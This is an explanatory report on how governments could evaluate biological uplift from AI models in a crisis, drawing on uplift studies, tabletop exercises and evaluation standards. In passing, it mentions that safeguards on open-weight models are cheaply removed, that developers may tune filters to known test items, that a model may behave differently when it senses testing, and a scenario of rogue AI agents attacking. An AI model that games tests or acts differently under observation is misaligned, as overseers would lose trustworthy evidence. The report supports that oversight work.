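# Standardised evaluation of biological risk from AI models in a crisis

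## What biological uplift is, and what a government has to decide

Biological uplift is how much more a person can do towards causing biological harm with an AI model than without it. AI models now help scientists plan experiments, interpret results and design proteins, and the same help could serve someone who wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Some governments test models for uplift, as do developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a biological emergency, or after a sudden report about a dangerous model, a government may have only days to judge whether a model materially helps people do harm and to act on that judgement.

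According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, nobody had carried out a biological attack with AI help as of February 2026. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy anticipated "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" within a year, referring to the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Hausenloy is policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, which builds tests of models' skill in virology.

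The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public body that tests such models. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It evaluates cyber, chemical and biological capabilities with the voluntary cooperation of developers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. By November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on it, its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is now part of the Cabinet Office and aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced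 AI. It tests leading systems before and after release, and in mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

### Relative and absolute uplift

In an invented example, a thousand people with no laboratory training attempt a difficult biological task with a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another thousand attempt it with both a search engine and an AI model, and 40 succeed. Relative uplift is the ratio of the two success rates, 4% to 2%, or a factor of two. A newspaper can truthfully report that the model doubles a novice's chances. Absolute uplift is the difference between the rates, 2 percentage points. The developer can also truthfully reply that 96% of novices fail with its model, compared with 98% without it.

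Suppose a different model raises the success rate of trained biologists from 40% to 50%. This model looks milder on the relative measure, with a ratio of only 1.25, but its absolute increase of 10 percentage points is five times the other model's.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines uplift in an attack's success as a ratio of probabilities, while *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines the uplift from an AI assistant as a difference in expected harm. Developers often avoid choosing between these measures in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond public tools without specifying how much uplift is material.

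A percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of people it applies to. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, estimated how many people in three groups could make a virus in a laboratory, now and with coaching from a future model. The percentages are his judgements, not measurements, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

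| Group | Size | Able without AI help | Able with AI help | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | about 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 times | 20 points |
| Science and engineering graduates | about 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 times | 10 points |
| Everyone else in the model | about 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 points |

The PhDs have the smallest gain when it is measured as a ratio, but the largest when it is measured as a difference. They add only about 30,000 newly capable people, compared with 2 million among the graduates. An official who hears only one of these figures could get a very different impression depending on which one it is.

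### Compared with what?

The baseline for comparison is what the person would have used without the model. Most studies use internet search. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift relative to "public tools alone".

Much of the public argument about chatbots and weapons is about this baseline. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test AI products told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The reply has some force, but public information can still be hard to find and put together. Jasper Götting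 of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk from AI, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing one question and "trying and probably failing" to collect the pieces. Measuring that difference requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

Uplift can also be measured against baselines other than search. If the novices who succeed 4% of the time with the new model would succeed 2% of the time with search, 3% with last year's model and 3.8% with a model that anyone can download free, then the new model doubles their chances compared with search, raises them by a third compared with last year's model, and barely changes them compared with the free one. The right baseline depends on the decision. A government that wants to know whether withdrawing this one model would make anybody safer should compare it with whatever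 people would use instead, which may well be the free download. A government deciding how much to spend on defences against AI-assisted attacks in general should use a world with search and no AI as its baseline.

Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a large cumulative increase. If ten successive models each improve on the last by a tenth, a success rate of 2% rises to about 5.2% without any single comparison looking alarming.

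### Who gets the help, and where the path narrows

Helping novices do what experts already can increases the number of capable people, while extending what experts can do may increase the worst harm that anyone can cause. Evaluators mostly study novices, but they define the term differently. In the biological part of the study by Gupta and colleagues, for example, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have finished a biology degree.

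A commenter on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argued for this focus on novices with a deliberately crude sum. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, then 300 million Americans include 300 such people, and 200,000 biology PhDs include 0.2 of one. The reply accepted the numbers but called expert uplift "a leading indicator", meaning that it appears before the wider danger does. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that a state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once the programme has specialists, private data and automated laboratories.

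The type of model also matters. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, take and produce text, and almost anyone can use them. Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences, and they predict structures or propose new sequences. They are harder to use. The Transformer reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and understood little of the results. So, roughly, general-purpose models help the less skilled and biological models help the skilled. This pattern may not last, because software agents built on general-purpose models can increasingly run the specialist tools for their users. Biological models are also subject to looser controls. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as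 potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Information is only part of what any attacker needs. An attack generally involves planning, getting materials, laboratory work and then release. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research organisation, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

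A bottleneck is the stage that most limits an attempt's chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through planning, 40% of obtaining materials, 5% of succeeding in the laboratory and 40% of managing a release. The attempt needs all four, so its overall chance is their product, 0.4%. A model that guarantees success in planning raises this to 0.8%. One that guarantees success in planning, materials and release raises it only to 5%, because the laboratory stage still fails 95% of the time. But a model that improves only the laboratory stage, from 5% to 50%, raises the overall chance from 0.4% to 4%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this reasoning to current models and places the tightest limits in physical work and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Large gains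 at the informational stages may therefore change the real risk only slightly.

Evaluators therefore need a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what pathway. Without one, nobody can tell whether a high test score relates to a bottleneck or to a stage that was never difficult.

### Three kinds of evaluation, none of them a measure of risk

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare methods. The group's founding document, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, distinguishes three kinds of test that press reports tend to treat as one.

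A capability evaluation tests how well a model performs specified tasks. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or exercises, or a red-team exercise, in which experts probe the model as an adversary would. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks. A low score is evidence that a capability is absent only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance.

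A safeguard evaluation tests whether the controls on a model prevent harmful assistance under stated conditions. If a model refuses every dangerous request, the controls worked in that configuration, but the underlying model may still have the knowledge. NIST explains that developers therefore frequently provide CAISI with versions that have the safeguards reduced or removed.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares participants who have access to a model with participants who do not. Its result is specific to the participants, tasks and baseline used. The study needs enough participants to detect an effect that would matter in practice, because otherwise a finding of "no significant difference" means very little.

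The distinction can change a study's conclusion. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which were which. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Someone who saw only the ratings of the model-assisted plans would have concluded that the model was dangerous in every domain.

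None of the three directly measures biological risk, as NTI states. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they get caught, and how far an outbreak spreads. Righetti shows how much judgement it takes to estimate risk from these measurements. He assumed that AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a complex virus and also helps attackers with operational planning. He then multiplied estimates of the number of capable people, the tiny share who would try, and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from roughly 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15%, which is also his central estimate without the extra AI help, to 13%.

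### Three crises and five decisions

A government that has to act quickly has, broadly, five things it can do about a model, on its own authority or by asking the developer:

- suspend it, so that nobody can use it for the time being;
- restrict it, for instance to vetted researchers, or by switching off some functions;
- add safeguards, such as stronger filters or closer monitoring of accounts;
- warn the public, other governments, or the companies that sell synthetic DNA;
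- leave it alone.

Officials have rehearsed choices like these in crisis exercises. What they need from an evaluator depends on what kind of crisis it is.

In an outbreak where investigators suspect AI help, the urgent questions are whether somebody used a model, which one, and whether more attacks may follow. A capability evaluation is of limited help, because a model's score is the same whether or not the attacker used it. A high score therefore cannot show that the model played a part, though a very low score after thorough elicitation could rule that out. The developer's account records are likely to be better evidence. Suspending a model also has an unusual drawback during an outbreak, since scientists may be relying on the same tools to fight it. Chan and colleagues note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus would evade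 immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

A report that a released model is dangerous raises different questions: whether other testers can reproduce the worrying answers, whether those answers add anything beyond the baseline, and whether current safeguards stop them. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can add safeguards or restrict the model for every user at once. SFist reports that after the Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested one chatbot and reported his findings, its maker added safeguards, though Relman considered them insufficient. Developers sometimes add safeguards before anyone has demonstrated uplift. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

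Most of those options disappear when a capable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. The developer cannot recall the copies or enforce controls on them. Guerra's team at RAND examined several such models and found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, so evaluating those safeguards is nearly worthless. The evaluator has to assess what the model can do without controls and what it might do after users have trained it further, which no test on the day of release can fully cover. A government can press websites to stop offering the file, but that does not remove the copies people already have. Its remaining options are mostly measures outside the model: warnings, tighter screening of DNA orders, and earlier detection of outbreaks.

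Such a release can also weaken the case for acting against other models. If a hosted model offers its users nothing that the free one lacks, suspending it takes a tool away from legitimate researchers but barely hinders an attacker, who can download the free model instead.

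## What officials did in simulated crises

Officials have little real experience of such decisions, so most of the evidence on how they would make them comes from tabletop exercises, in which a facilitator presents a group with an invented crisis and asks what they would do. RAND has run exercises on an AI-generated virus, its European arm has run others on AI-assisted hacking, and NTI staged one on bioterrorism at the Munich Security Conference.

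### The president's advisers, for two hours

RAND's virus exercises belong to a series called Infinite Potential, which deals with crises involving very capable AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the standard format. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, then they discuss their aims and options and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation.

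Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare notes from several sessions, looking for the judgements that the advice depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had.

Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios. Running more would not show how likely any of these crises is, because the designers choose what happens. Repetition does help researchers find where decisions stall. If several groups get stuck on the same question, a real meeting may well get stuck there too. How far that holds depends partly on who is playing. In the four sessions that Smith and colleagues report, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

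### An escaped virus and a race for weapons

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Players have to respond to the pandemic and to the risk that a rival will deliberately release another virus.

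The officials' recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements, including whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer. In the ordinary sense of the words, a force multiplier makes existing weapons programmes and terrorist groups more effective, while a game changer creates new threats. Officials who hold the first view can mostly do more of what biosecurity agencies already do, but those who hold the second have a reason to seek new kinds of control. Uplift studies can inform this judgement, but a study of novices doesn't show how much the same model would help a state laboratory, and the scenario includes both.

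Participants also had to judge whether it would work better to restrict AI models or to focus on specific threat actors. Restricting models does not stop a government that has its own, and focusing on specific actors works only if intelligence agencies know who they are. Testing a model can inform only the decision about whether to restrict it.

The other judgements were further from anything a test could measure. Participants had to consider what the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might be, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

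Participants ranked enhanced biological surveillance and early warning first among capabilities. They also proposed proliferation monitoring and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. One plausible reason for the ranking is that detecting outbreaks early is useful whether the cause is an accident, a state or a terrorist, and whether or not anyone used an AI model. The result gives some support to those who would put resilience ahead of model testing, but perhaps not much, because the scenario centres on a virus that has already escaped. Restricting a model at that point can't prevent the outbreak.

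### A recurring wish for quick analysis

The clearest demand for technical assessment in the series comes from a scenario unrelated to biology. In the sessions Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

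The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Because they could not do both, they asked for a government capability to analyse AI models quickly, assess the threat and help trace an attack to its source. They were unsure what form this capability should take. Many noted that most people with the relevant skills work in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with the AI companies.

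Girven reports a similar wish from another scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task) within twelve months. A US company then claims to have built it already and asks Washington for support. One common theme across six sessions was the need for "credible technical verification".

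So players facing quite different crises wanted somebody to examine the model and report back quickly. It is unclear whether they would have acted on the report. Players in the cyberattack sessions had no way to get such an examination, and Smith and colleagues suggest providing one in future runs to see how much it helps. A useful exercise on biological risk would give some groups a standardised test report and others only the developer's statement, then compare their decisions. It could not show whether the test would have worked, because the designers would have written the test result themselves.

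### When the developer is the only source

Officials in RAND Europe's exercises had to make decisions with this kind of statement from a developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks.

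The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks independently. They had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them, including voluntary risk assessments that might be biased. The developer had an interest in playing down any risk that could get its product restricted. The government in the scenario also had an interest in believing the developer, because acting against a national champion meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage.

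In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints, and the officials lost whatever leverage they had gained from dealing with a single developer.

Participants wanted several things in place before a real crisis:

- thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis;
- independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks;
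- regular channels for information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more of it;
- international arrangements that can start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

Without thresholds set in advance for triggering their government's emergency procedures, participants in the simulated crises spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A standardised evaluation would also need an agreed test score above which a model counts as dangerous, but that is a separate threshold, and a country could agree on one without the other. Participants also found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than either broad warnings or silence.

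The dependence on the developer would probably carry over from hacking to biology, since it comes from a lack of independent testers and has little to do with the kind of harm. It should be less severe in the United Kingdom and the United States, where ministers can turn to UK AISI or CAISI. The trigger for a crisis is harder to transfer. Officials could assess the pace and scale of attacks that FlowGPT's misuse had already produced, whereas a report that a model helps people make a pathogen may arrive before there are any victims. A biological trigger would then have to rest much more on evidence about the model itself.

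### The Munich inquiry

In NTI's February 2025 exercise, 14 senior leaders and experts from government, industry and research worked through a biological attack on the fictional country of Ankovia (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). In the scenario, an extremist group that includes trained microbiologists poses as a synthetic biology start-up, engineers a virus with the help of biological AI models, and releases it.

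The story has three stages. In the first, set in July 2026, there are almost 55,000 cases in 13 countries, and scientists suspect a deliberate release because the virus shows signs of genetic engineering. Four weeks later, there are more than 360,000 cases, investigators have identified the group, and evidence from its compound confirms that it used AI tools. The last stage is a year later, with more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. The participants now act as members of an international commission of inquiry and recommend ways to prevent such misuse.

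Confirmation that AI played a part comes from seized evidence, not from testing a model, and arrives after cases have risen more than sixfold. The participants' main policy task was also retrospective. They compared measures to prevent a future attack and did not have to decide within days whether to suspend a particular model, so the exercise is better evidence about prevention than about emergency decisions.

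They judged each measure by its effectiveness, its feasibility and the likely cost to science.

| Measure | What participants thought of it |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which opens powerful biological models only to users with a legitimate purpose | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
| Incentives, such as making biosecurity a condition of research grants | Supported, especially at national level |
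| Screening built into a model to catch dangerous designs | Medium to high effectiveness and medium feasibility; one participant said current tools "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Relatively easy to introduce, but several participants feared "security theater" |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided, with doubts about international enforcement |
| Controls on training data | The least support: hard to implement and potentially damaging to research |

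Managed access comes too late, however, for the many biological tools that are already open-source.

Participants considered the scenario plausible, and none of them supported a "wait and see" approach. Their judgement carries some weight because of who they were, but it is not an estimate of how likely the scenario is. Several described it as the kind of event that worries security professionals despite its assumed low probability. The death toll comes from a model whose designers assumed, among other things, that nobody was immune and that no vaccine would arrive for 400 days, so it is not a forecast either.

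The participants also disagreed about AI's contribution, much as the RAND players did. Many expected it to let less skilled people attempt what only sophisticated groups can do now. Others replied that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and the tacit knowledge to use them. One participant doubted that states needed AI much, since they usually have the expertise already. Another thought that AI might help non-state groups more with attack and states more with defence, through better surveillance and faster vaccines.

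The group wanted an international forum that could discuss, among other things, "red lines", meaning capability levels, set in advance, that would trigger immediate action. These red lines are more like a pass mark for a model than the European officials' crisis triggers are. Participants also warned that hasty measures could create a false sense of security while leaving the main vulnerabilities in place.

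Severance and colleagues drew four recommendations from the discussion, which they present as their own and not necessarily the participants':

- governments, industry and philanthropic organisations should fund research into safeguards for AI in biology;
- national governments should establish institutes for AI safety and security whose work includes biology;
- international partners should develop and share best practices through a global platform;
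- scientists and security agencies should use AI to strengthen biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

The second recommendation comes closest to standardised testing. The institutes would act as "technical evaluation authorities" for the safeguards that industry proposes, and would use threat intelligence to design their tests. These tests would evaluate only safeguards, so an institute would also need to run capability evaluations and uplift studies to be of much use when a capable open-weight model appeared.

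They point to NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum as the global platform. NTI and Concordia AI, whose founder took part in the Munich exercise, now convene their international working group of evaluators through the forum. The group's task includes working out how evaluators should interpret their findings for the people who decide on a model's safeguards, access and release.

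## What a standardised evaluation would have to fix in advance

The quick analysis that RAND's players wanted involves a series of choices, almost any of which can change the answer. A standardised evaluation settles these choices before a crisis, which avoids arguments during it and prevents anyone from picking the convenient option after seeing the results. It has to settle ten things: when to start, what to ask, which system to test, how much effort to put into elicitation, which tasks to use, what to compare the model with, how to mark its answers, how often to repeat the test, what to report, and what officials will do about each possible result.

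### When to start and what to ask

The trigger is the event that starts the test. Without an agreed trigger, officials may spend the first days debating whether a report is serious enough, as the European players did, or they may order a test after every alarming news story and wear out the few people who can run one. A good trigger is one an official can check within hours, such as a second group of testers reproducing the worrying answers or a new open-weight model passing an agreed score on a public test.

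The closest published proposal concerns routine checks rather than crises. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called), lists three grounds for scrutinising a biological AI model: its developer claims a capability of concern, it was trained on highly sensitive biological data, or its training used more than about 10²³ computing operations. An official can read a developer's claims in minutes, but the training data is harder to check. The centre wanted new tools for detecting sensitive data so that governments could verify what developers said about it. It also expected the computing threshold to need regular revision as training became more efficient.

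Evaluators need a more specific question than "is this model dangerous?" before testing starts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and its example of a threat model is more usable. It describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. Evaluators can then test whether the model gives PhD-level advice on such techniques in a form that this group can use.

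A standardised evaluation would have to specify the attacker in advance, because the appropriate test depends on who the attacker is. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a state would ask a model detailed questions about cutting-edge methods, while a small extremist cell would ask more basic ones. If the attacker isn't specified, evaluators may test the model with the kind of questions a small cell would ask, and officials may take the result as reassurance about states.

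A standardised evaluation also has to specify just as precisely what it tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a taxonomy in December 2024 that separates scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate steps of the work. A model could do well on one and badly on another. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators who are short of time to settle first which decision the result is for.

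### Which system, and how hard to push it

NTI treats a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes the model's standing instructions, tools, safeguards and settings, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what the evaluators tested. One setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model does before it answers. NTI's example is an evaluator who sets it to "high" instead of "max". This can change the score even though the developer has released nothing new. Evaluators do not always report the setting, so two agencies could publish different scores for what looks like the same model, and a minister could not tell whether one of them had made a mistake.

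The evaluation would also have to specify which version of the model to test, particularly for a hosted model, which its developer may change within hours of an alarming report. In that case, the evaluators should test both the version that caused the alarm, if the developer still has it, and the version now in use.

The same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, some compress it to save money or limit how much text it can take in. Evaluators who run their own copy of an open-weight model are especially likely to get a degraded version. The network suggests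 testing the model on a few questions first and investigating if the results differ substantially from the developer's published scores.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test with safeguards on or off. For a hosted model, officials usually need both results. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. But removing safeguards doesn't guarantee that the model will show its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that stops a model refusing can also make it less capable.

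Elicitation can make a score too high or, if testers put in too little effort, too low. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% when testers add supporting software, allow it more computing resources and keep the best of five answers.

If evaluators tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, the prompts become fitted to those questions and the score comes out too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

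Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The network advises always keeping the marking the same, but letting prompts vary when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. A crisis protocol could then standardise the effort, with the same staff hours, computing budget and tools for each model.

A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Evaluators can search its output for signs of this, but finding none doesn't show that the model behaved normally.

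### Which tasks, and who has seen them

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers mean it to measure. A multiple-choice virology exam may be a valid test of textbook knowledge, but it is a poor test of whether a model could help a novice rescue a failed experiment. In a crisis, evaluators will be tempted to use whatever test is ready, and officials may then read a knowledge score as a measure of practical help. The International Network warns that automated marking also draws evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily mark.

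An average score can also understate or overstate what a model can do. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions about tacit knowledge, but whose correct answers might together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. They also describe the opposite problem, in which ten or twenty questions all depend on the same skill, so a small improvement in the model looks like a large one.

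Their framework tries to prevent both errors by dividing an attack into broad categories of activity, then into elements, tasks, the queries an attacker might have, and finally the prompts that evaluators give the model. Evaluators can then add up the results for each task or category to see where the model helps most. The framework also covers non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection. So far it deals only with bacteria. A deeper limitation is that, as far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who writes these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the designers have to rely on past cases and deduction.

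A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. This is a particular problem for rule-out tests, where evaluators treat a low score as evidence that a danger is absent, but a high score does little to show that the danger is present. If every recent model scores high, the test can no longer rule out the danger for any of them, and a government that orders it in an emergency will learn nothing new. Somebody therefore has to keep harder tasks in reserve and check them against each new generation of models.

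Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, so that its score partly reflects memory. In a capability evaluation, this makes the model look more capable than it is, which could lead officials to impose needless restrictions. In a safeguard evaluation, prior knowledge of the test is more likely to produce false reassurance, because a developer who knows which requests the evaluators will send could tune its filters to block exactly those. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about what companies may do when a test matters to them.

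Evaluators usually protect their tests by keeping them secret. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. It also inserts canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked questions easier to find. Its contracts forbid developers to train on its tests, and it gives them only overall scores so they cannot work out which tasks to train for.

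Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they are good. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing at least one sample question, with any dangerous parts blacked out, and stating whether it is typical. An independent body can inspect the sensitive material and vouch for it.

Evaluators face a similar conflict over internet access. A model with internet access may look up the answers to a published benchmark, so the International Network recommends turning access off where the task does not need it. But a real attacker would have access, and evaluators can leave it on if they keep the questions private.

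### Comparisons, marking and chance

An uplift study has a built-in baseline, but the score from a capability evaluation has to be compared with the scores of human experts, novices or other models on the same questions. Otherwise, officials cannot tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. A badly chosen comparison may mislead them, since almost any new model will look impressive beside an old one.

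Evaluators should collect the human scores before a crisis, because recruiting and testing people takes time. They also need to record who the people were. McCaslin and colleagues note that "expert" can cover many levels and kinds of expertise, and that some evaluators mark people only on questions in their own field but mark the model on every question. A claim that a model "beats experts" may depend on who was tested and which questions they answered.

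The same answers can also get different scores depending on how they are marked. A marking scheme that is too rigid may penalise a correct answer for using different units, while one that is too lenient may let vague answers pass. When a model marks the answers, it may favour models from its own family, as McCaslin and colleagues report. They ask evaluators to disclose who wrote the marking scheme, whether human graders knew which answers came from a model, and how often graders agreed. The International Network recommends checking automated marks against human ones on a representative sample.

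The protocol also has to specify how many attempts at each question count. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly each time, its chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The higher figure is relevant to an expert who can recognise the correct answer among five, while 20% is closer to what a novice gets, since a novice may not be able to tell which answer is correct. The choice depends on the threat model, and an evaluator who makes it after seeing the results can more than triple the reported score.

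Reliability is how consistent a test's results are across repeated runs, different graders, or different but comparable sets of tasks. Language models usually give varying answers to the same question, and some variation remains even at the setting meant to remove it. If evaluators run the test only once, they cannot separate the model's ability from luck.

Repeating a test doesn't remove all the uncertainty in its result. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In an extreme case, a model always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong, so it scores 60% however many times evaluators run the test. But if those questions are a random sample of the problems an attacker might meet, the model's success rate on all such problems could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 70%. Evaluators could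 narrow that range only by adding more questions.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model for NIST that separates these sources of uncertainty and also estimates how difficult each question is. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 AI models on three general benchmarks, none of which tests biological misuse. A crisis protocol could adopt the method, but at a minimum it would have to require an uncertainty range with every score. Otherwise officials may act on a three-point difference between two models that is well within the margin of error.

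### The report and the decision rule

If evaluators can decide after the test what to report, they can leave out the runs that went badly, and the developer can announce the most flattering figure. The International Network recommends preregistration, which for AI tests means writing and approving the plan, and even a draft of the report, before the evaluators get access to the model. In an emergency, it also helps that the evaluators start with a form to fill in.

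McCaslin and colleagues give the fullest account of what belongs on the form. Their standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profits. It covers the threat model, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, performance, human comparisons and interpretation. Readers can score a report by giving it one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The interpretation criteria would be especially useful in a crisis, because evaluators have to state what evidence would overturn their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results, and whether anyone notable disagreed. STREAM is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge the test themselves, so a report can score full marks even if the test was poor.

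The protocol should also settle who controls the text of the published report. SecureBio shares its reports with developers before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable findings. If it redacts anything, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

Officials need to decide before the test how they will respond to each possible result. If they choose a threshold after seeing the result, a government could set it just above a national champion's score to protect the company, or just below it to look tough. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose these scores before the test. In their hypothetical example, a score below 60%, the level of human novices, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level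 skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill and calls for more testing.

Such a threshold settles what the evidence means, but what to do about it depends on how officials weigh two possible mistakes. If they think that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would be 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, they should restrict whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If they think it would be only twice as bad, the probability has to exceed 1 in 3. Evaluators can help estimate the probability, but the weighting is a political judgement, and ministers should make it before they know which company it will affect.

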